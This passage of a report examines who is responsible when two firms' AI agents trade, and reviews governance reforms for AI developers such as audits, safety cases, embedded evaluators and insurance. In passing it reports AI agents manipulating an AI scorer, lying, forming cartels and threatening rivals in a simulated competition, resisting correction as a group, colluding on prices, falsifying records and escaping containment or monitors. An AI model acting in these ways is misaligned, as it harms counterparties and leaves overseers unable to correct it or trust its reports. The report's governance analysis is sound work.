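| Company | What it can see | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haulage company | Its own agent's records and the messages it receives | Its agent's instructions, tools and spending limit | Its own agent, but not an order that the wholesaler has accepted |
| Wholesaler | Its own agent's records and the messages it receives | Its agent's instructions and lowest price | Its own agent and the shipment |
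| Platform | Every message and order on the platform, but not how either agent reasons | Message formats, waiting periods and membership rules | Trade on the platform, but not elsewhere |
| Marlow's developer | At most, the purchasing agent's side | Marlow's training and safeguards | The haulage company's access to Marlow |
| The other developer | At most, the sales agent's side | Its own model's training and safeguards | The wholesaler's access to that model |

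None of the five companies can see how both agents reached the agreement, set rules for all five, or shut everything down in one step. If the haulage company switches off its agent on Wednesday morning, its order for 400 tyres remains in place.

Deals between two firms' agents still seem to be rare. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but that the suppliers still use people. Agents also negotiate haulage rates for freight operators such as DHL, again mostly with people. These findings come partly from conversations with a selection of companies in mid-2026, so they may miss firms that keep quiet about what they are trying.

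### The Australian framework

The Gradient Institute wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* for the Australian government as a follow-up to its 2025 guide on agents within one organisation. Reid and colleagues sort agent systems into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents in a system.

- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent.
- Under federated governance, several organisations use agents under shared rules, which they negotiate themselves or accept from a mediator such as a marketplace.
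- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure and nobody has authority over all of them.

The tyre deal is federated because both firms have accepted the platform's terms. If the agents had found each other on the open web, they would have been in an open environment.

Reid and colleagues write that a firm enters a tier through its own decisions about deployment, but they warn of an exception. If a supplier replaces its salesperson with an agent, a system that the buyer designed for dealing with people now includes an agent the buyer doesn't control. The supplier made this change deliberately, but the buyer has entered a new tier by default and may not know it.

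For each tier, the framework traces how the conditions of a deployment lead to failures and identifies controls that could prevent or limit them. In the tyre deal, one condition is that the two firms use "delivery" differently, and the failure is a depot without tyres. An agreed definition could prevent it, and a cancellation period would limit the damage. A joint test would check whether these measures work, and a shared record of messages would support all of these controls.

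The framework also identifies who can apply each control. In the federated tier, each firm can act on its own agents, the two firms can bind themselves by agreement, and whoever runs the shared infrastructure can build in checks. Reid and colleagues say little about developers because they treat a firm and its model vendor as jointly deploying one agent. This keeps the framework simple but leaves open whether the firm or the vendor should act.

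The table applies the framework to the tyre deal. The last column is a judgement about this example.

| What could go wrong | Who could act, and how | Could each company reasonably expect another to act? |
|---|---|---|
| The agents mean different things by "delivery" | The firms can agree on definitions, and the platform can require a standard form | Yes |
| A malicious instruction passes from one agent to the other | Each firm can filter what its agent reads, and the platform can restrict and trace messages | Yes |
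| After a dispute, nobody can join up the records | Each firm can sign its own records, and the platform can keep a shared log | Yes |
| Nobody has tested the two agents together | The agreement can require joint tests, and the platform can host them | Yes |
| The purchasing agent spends too much | The haulage company can check the limit before each purchase, and the platform can add a cancellation period | No, the limit is the haulage company's job |
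| The purchasing agent reveals confidential information | The haulage company can restrict what the agent knows and check what it sends | No, the information is the haulage company's |
| Several wholesalers' agents settle on high prices | Wholesalers can monitor their agents, and the platform can look for matching price rises | No, but the wholesalers profit from the failure |

In the rows marked "Yes", each company has a plausible reason to wait. The haulage company assumes the "delivery date" on the platform's order form means arrival at the depot, while the wholesaler has always used it to mean departure from the warehouse. The platform supplied the form and assumes that people in the tyre trade know what their own words mean. Reid and colleagues point out that a standard form doesn't help if each side reads the same field differently.

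The buyer clearly controls its agent's spending limit, but a mistake is harder to undo than it would be inside one firm. In an example from the framework, a buyer lowers its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The seller now has a binding order, and the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

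Pricing agents can keep prices high without ever exchanging a message, because they can learn that undercutting a rival only provokes another cut. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, though these did not use language models. The platform is best placed to notice such a pattern, but if it takes a percentage of each sale, it also profits from high prices.

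Cost can also stop the firms and the platform from fixing a problem they all know about. Suppose that mistaken orders cost the platform's 70 member firms £210,000 a year, or £3,000 each. A firm could protect itself for £5,000 a year, but that is more than it would save. The platform could prevent nearly all the mistakes with a confirmation step costing £50,000 a year, but it bears none of the losses. An annual fee of about £715 per firm would pay for the step and could leave every firm better off, but somebody has to propose it and get the members to agree.

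### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by 44 researchers, distinguishes three kinds of failure between agents. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fail to cooperate (conflict), and agents may cooperate when they should compete (collusion). The report also describes seven conditions that make these failures more likely: private information, the way agents are connected, competitive pressure, feedback loops, difficulty in making credible promises, goals or abilities that only the group has, and security weaknesses.

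Its most important point for the tyre deal is that agents can each be aligned with their owners and still together produce a result that none of the owners wanted. Suppose 30 haulage companies need 100 tyres each, and the wholesaler has 2,700 in stock, 10% too few. Its agent serves the largest orders first, as instructed. The purchasing agents, whose instructions are never to run out, learn this and order 200 tyres each. The wholesaler now sees orders for 6,000 tyres and a shortage of 55%. If it doubles production, it will be left with thousands of tyres that nobody needs. Testing each agent separately would not have revealed the problem, because each one followed its instructions competently.

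An agent may also treat another agent differently from how it treats a person. In one of the report's experiments, researchers trained a small language model on 120 documents that mentioned how to manipulate such models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score highly. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that another AI would do the scoring, but never when told that a person would. The model was weak by today's standards and had been trained on documents that mentioned manipulation, so the experiment shows only that this can happen. Still, it is a reason not to rely on tests with human buyers once the wholesaler's customers start using agents.

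Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, drew similar lessons in August 2026 from incidents including the Hugging Face attack. Agents can lose safety properties when they act as a group. In research he cites, agents that would each accept correction from people could resist it together. He also recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, because agents built on the same model tend to fail together.

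The tyre deal already involves two developers, but that may give less protection than it appears to. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Anderson acknowledges that some of his claims are speculative, and notes one study that found it easy so far to stop bad ideas spreading between agents. His main incidents involved groups of agents built on one developer's models, not agents of firms with opposing interests. His most relevant evidence for the tyre deal comes from a simulated business competition, in which Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds after Anthropic had trained it to resist hostile agents. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training and to business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when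 the company left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8. A developer could therefore change how the wholesaler's agent bargains without either trading firm changing its instructions.

### What the contracts leave out

The five companies in the tyre deal form ten pairs, and contracts probably cover only five of them. Each trading firm has a contract with its developer and another with the platform, and the two firms have a sales contract with each other. The haulage company has no contract with the developer whose training may have made the sales agent dishonest. If Marlow's developer has a usage policy that forbids deception, the policy binds the haulage company, which is the developer's customer, but not the wholesaler.

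The platform's terms of service can do more, because both firms have to accept them. They can define honest dealing, require tests, allocate liability and name an arbitrator. But they don't bind the developers, and a clause on who pays for a failure doesn't require anyone to look for it beforehand. Contracts can also shift a risk to a firm that can't reduce it. For example, a developer might make the haulage company responsible for everything its agent does, including behaviour that only the developer could have trained out of the model.

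Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and academia for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. Many felt that they lacked the power or ability to address the questions in responsible AI guidelines, or that doing so wasn't their job. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers link this to modularity, which means building software from parts that people can use without knowing how they work. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also splits up people's sense of responsibility and the knowledge they need to foresee harm.

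The interviews took place before businesses began to use today's agents, and interviews with 27 people cannot show how common the attitude is. But the pattern fits the tyre deal well. An engineer at Marlow's developer can say that tyre orders are the customer's business. The engineer who set up the purchasing agent can say that honesty is a property of the model, and an engineer at the platform can say that the platform only carries messages. Each is right about their own part. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain.

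The law may not settle the matter either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. If neither a developer nor a user should have expected the harm, perhaps neither is liable. In early 2025, there was little case law on what they should expect of agents. Once a court has established who is responsible for each agent, it could apply joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the full sum from any responsible party and leaves the parties to divide it among themselves.

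### Who should be responsible?

The strongest candidate is the deployer. The haulage company chose to use an agent, set the agent's limit and benefits from its work, and anyone harmed can easily identify the company. It can also refuse to deal with unknown sellers and require a person to approve large purchases. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a firm that uses AI may not know about a risk. Its suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when their products interact. Liability would encourage the haulage company to ask the agent's developer more questions, but a small customer can't insist on answers.

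A developer can correct a fault in thousands of agents at once, and only the developer knows how it trained the model. Developers could also do much more. In published system cards, Anderson found hardly any tests of how agents behave in groups, apart from the simulated business competition and some basic tests of Claude Opus 5. But Marlow's developer doesn't know the haulage company's budget or what "delivery" means in the tyre trade. If the developer were held responsible for every purchase, it might forbid purchases altogether.

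A shared body could deal with the risks that everyone leaves to someone else. Suppose the platform's 70 members are 40 haulage companies and 30 wholesalers, which form 1,200 buyer–seller pairs. If half the firms on each side use Marlow, an update to Marlow changes at least one agent in 900 of those pairs. No single firm could retest all 900, but the platform could set up one test environment and have the members' agents trade there.

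*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) compares such a body's task to the governance of shipping, in which ships broadcast their position and identity and treaties oblige countries to cooperate. But a ship can't copy itself or return a second later under a new name, so shared rules for agents would depend on first tying each agent to an accountable firm. Competitors can cooperate on such problems. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the interbank messaging network, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. But a trial among banks is much easier to organise than common rules for firms whose software vendors follow incompatible standards, and members may leave a platform whose rules cost them money.

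No single answer covers every row of the table, so it makes more sense to divide responsibility. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing it according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, with the firm that uses the AI remaining primarily responsible. In the tyre deal, the haulage company would then be responsible for the spending limit and the order, each developer for traits it trained into its model, and the platform for definitions, shared records and joint tests. The parties would still argue about their shares after an accident if each had contributed a little to it. Anyone harmed should therefore be able to claim from the firm whose agent they dealt with, and that firm could then claim from the others.

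If the agents trade on the open web, no platform operator shares in the safety decisions. Reid and colleagues find that nobody issues widely trusted identities for agents there, and that no single operator could halt a failure spreading across several platforms. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that tried from claims by the businesses it interrupted. The haulage company can still decide whether its agent may trade there and how much money the agent may risk.

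## Which reforms improve these decisions?

A reform has to fit the failure it is meant to prevent. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff found that agents were using a message board and let the test continue. A rule requiring work to stop after a serious alarm could have changed that decision. It would not have helped Anthropic, whose models reached real companies through an open connection that set off no alarm. Other dangerous industries have tried most of the reforms that people now propose for AI, and researchers who study those industries disagree about how much any of these reforms can achieve.

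### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because each is one more part that can interact with the rest.

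Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed aircraft believing that war had begun.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other "high-reliability organisations" that seemed to contradict Perrow. They found that carrier crews trained constantly and checked one another's work, and that even a junior sailor could halt a landing. In an emergency, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank.

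The Berkeley group mostly chose organisations with good records, so it could not show that organisations with bad records lack the same habits. Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because a plant without an accident may not have had one yet. Sagan compared both theories with the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses and judged Perrow's the better guide, partly because secrecy and fear of blame had kept people from learning.

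OpenAI's July test fits Perrow's description well because agents found an unplanned way to communicate through a shared software service and acted faster than staff could follow. Under his theory, the best remedies simplify or slow the system, for example by training models without live internet access. A developer can also give on-call staff the right to stop a test, which the carrier research supports.

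Neither theory gives developers a way to measure how safe they are, and the methods that airlines and nuclear plants use for this don't work well for AI. An aircraft design stays in service for decades, and regulators expect its maker to show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is around one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can support such an estimate because they have long records of how parts fail. Nobody has comparable records for a model that its developer will replace within months, and the AI industry has no settled standard for what counts as safe. Unlike a new aircraft, a new model may also try to get around a barrier that contained the previous one.

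### An auditor who reports to the board

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends that these developers have internal auditors, as large banks already do. His proposal builds on the "three lines of defence" model, in which the people who do risky work manage its risks, a separate risk office supports and challenges them, and internal auditors check whether both are doing their jobs. The auditors report to the board and are independent of senior management.

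Suppose the developer of Marlow, the hypothetical software model, has a rule that someone must watch its test agents overnight. The test team writes a rota and the safety office approves it. In August an auditor compares the rota with the monitoring logs and finds that nobody was on duty on nine of thirty nights. The safety office had missed this because it had read only the rota. The auditor tells the board, which gives the safety office a month to fix the problem, and she checks again in October.

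Audit is therefore a good remedy for decisions by default and for gradual drift, where people have stopped comparing practice with policy. It might also have revealed that some of Anthropic's reviewers were dismissing valid warnings about training tasks. Schuett acknowledges that audits add friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefit depends on whether the auditors recognise bad practice. For example, an auditor who can't read a training log will only check whether someone signed the form. Large banks also had internal auditors before 2008, and they did not prevent the financial crisis.

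### A safety case before a training run

A safety case requires people to justify a decision before they make it, whereas auditors usually review it afterward. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which Schuett co-wrote, says developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

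Marlow's developer might claim that a training run will not harm outsiders, and support this with evidence that the agents cannot reach the internet and that a monitor would catch them if they did. If containment fails in one run in 50 and the monitor misses one escape in ten, an unnoticed escape happens in one run in 500, provided the failures are independent. But an agent clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding, and if the monitor missed every escape, the figure would be one in 50. To make a good safety case, the team has to state and defend its assumption of independence.

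OpenAI's proposed training guidelines would have several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Managers responsible for the run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. This would be a real shift in authority at OpenAI, whose Safety Advisory Group can only advise on releases. However, the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

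Some of the technical guidelines address failures that have already happened. Developers should hide a model's chain of thought from the software that grades it, which Anthropic repeatedly failed to do. They should also store agents' records where nobody can alter them. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack found small falsified passages in some of the agents' records.

Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. But safety cases can become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

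AI makes empty paperwork easier to produce, and Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-generated documents can look coherent even when nobody understands the argument. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an older commentary that favoured giving several groups a veto, concedes that a company that isn't serious about such a system can easily ignore it. OpenAI wrote in November that it now uses safety cases and that its new requirements slow releases, but outsiders don't know whether anyone has vetoed a run.

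### Assessors with a desk at the developer

Outsiders might find out more about these decisions if they worked inside the company. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Under Anthropic's October arrangement with METR, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione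 dei modelli Claude*, evaluators must also be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it.

OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to model design; narrow redactions |
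| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company | Four months; restricted contact with staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results on internal-only models |
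| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the OpenAI assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If her manager has dismissed her concern, she can't discuss it privately with Apollo. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

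Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI controls too much of the investigation to call it independent. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism. Thezvi welcomes the work as a first step and notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This is the most serious gap, because it means that none of them would examine the decisions of 27 June and 7 July.

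METR's position at Anthropic is much stronger, but six people can read only a fraction of what a large developer produces. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors regulators place in big banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice. Bank examiners also work for a regulator, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

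An earlier METR project shows both the value of access and its limits. From August to October, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models and estimated that the pace had roughly doubled. Outsiders could hardly have learned this without access. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

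### Near misses and written dissent

On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

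The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to pass on such warnings. A pilot who makes a mistake sends a report to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for patterns and send out alerts. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional breaches that the pilot reports within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

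A similar system could have helped OpenAI, where one team saw agents using a message board in May and the leaders who handled incidents still didn't know in July. An analyst who received reports from every team might have connected the two sightings. Such a system works only if staff can report honest mistakes without losing their jobs and somebody has the time and authority to act on the reports. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because it can rise when work becomes more dangerous or when staff trust the system more.

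Anonymity is harder to protect in AI than in aviation, because thousands of pilots might have made a particular mistake, while perhaps three people were on call at an AI developer on the night of an incident. Sharing reports between rivals also requires a body they trust. American nuclear operators founded one, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after Three Mile Island. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body by early 2027. That body could also share reports between AI developers.

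A written decision record lets people see later what the decision-makers knew. Before a launch, Marlow's developer could write one page listing the options, the evidence, the person deciding, anyone who disagrees and why, and the result that would change the decision. That page would have shown how many testers were uneasy about GPT-4o and who overruled them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its staff file a formal "differing professional opinion", which a panel then reviews.

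Little direct evidence shows that named dissent prevents accidents, and it can expose the dissenter to retaliation. William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years and resigned over its leadership. He points out in *Principles for the AGI Race* that OpenAI could once have dismissed a dissenting member of its Safety Advisory Group and then pressed them to sign an agreement not to discuss the matter. OpenAI has since moved away from those agreements. Lawyers may also advise people to write as little as possible, because a court can demand the record. A board could reduce both problems by requiring a record for every major launch and making itself the only body that can remove a dissenting adviser.

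### Insurance that prices risk

None of these reforms changes a company's incentives if others will bear most of the harm. Mandatory insurance might change them. The law would make a developer liable for accidents and require it to buy insurance. The insurer would inspect the developer, charge more if its safeguards were weak, and refuse to cover the worst risks.

In the earlier example, delaying Marlow cost $100 million and had a 10% chance of preventing $2 billion of harm. An insurer covering all of that harm could cut the premium by up to $200 million in return for the delay, so the company could save money by waiting. If the insurer couldn't judge the risk and offered only $50 million, the company would still launch without the delay.

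Insurance can also make a company careless, because someone else pays for its accidents. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections and conditions outweigh this effect. He expects it to work best for catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers, since customers can punish a bad product themselves. He proposes a specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly, and would bar each developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. In the failures he reviews, insurers underpriced policies to win business or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information.

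Nuclear power offers a partial precedent for insuring AI. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor operators to buy private insurance, and it now also requires them to share any accident costs above that coverage. This gives each operator a reason to care how the others behave. But the act also limits the industry's total liability, and nuclear insurers deal with reactors that change slowly, while an AI insurer would have to set its first prices largely by guesswork.

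### What the law requires

Lawmakers have so far mostly required companies to describe their decisions, without telling them what to decide. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but a company can comply by following a weak one. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and which internal governance practices ensure that these reviews happen. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation.

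New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement starting in 2028. Audits could reveal whether companies follow their own frameworks, but their value will depend on whether auditors are allowed to examine actual decisions or only documents. These laws add to the rules on whistleblowers and incident reports.

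The EU's code of practice covers a company's internal organisation in the most detail. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking risks, and the code gives a head of internal audit as an example of who could do the checking. They must also give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's remaining risks are acceptable, and must generally bring in independent evaluators. They promise to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but they set the criteria themselves. Companies can choose not to sign, but they must still meet the AI Act's underlying duties.

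OpenAI applies its legal framework to models it has released and, "in some cases", to internal ones that might get around oversight. A dangerous test like the one in July could therefore receive less legal scrutiny than an ordinary product launch.

### What became of earlier promises

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These are sensible subjects, but the accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

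In 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and transparency, and others joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may protect its weights well without disclosing it, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the company broke its commitment. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a commitment they cannot check.

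A developer can also let a newer promise replace a stronger one. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports OpenAI's claim that its November assessments support its commitments under the accord. Thezvi observes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge of employee-like access, which the assessments do not meet.

### What caution costs

Some reforms cost far more than others. A decision record takes an afternoon to write and an internal audit team costs a few salaries, but monitoring is much more expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A developer that spends $1 billion a year running those models would pay another $200 million. OpenAI also reported significant costs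 and delays from making its research environments more secure.

Developers have little excuse for putting off cheap reforms such as records, audits and near-miss reports. These would not stop a determined chief executive, but they would make it harder for a warning to disappear or a default to go unquestioned. For the most dangerous training runs, a safety case backed by a real power to veto the run is worth the delay.

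Companies can fairly object that outside assessors might leak trade secrets, since the details that reveal a risk may themselves be secret. Letting companies redact the assessor's report is a reasonable compromise if the assessor can publicly challenge the redactions. Limiting whom the assessor may interview is harder to justify, because a confidentiality agreement can allow the assessor to learn trade secrets while barring their publication.

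The hardest objection is that careful companies may lose ground to careless ones. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it called for common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each limit. OpenAI proposed setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

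Common rules would remove much of the advantage of being careless, but only if everyone measured the same thing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between developers, according to the Greek site InfoCom. OpenAI's published figures also come from internal code that outsiders cannot check. Somebody would need access to every leading developer's models to take the measurements. METR, which now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, comes closest to having this access, but its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run.
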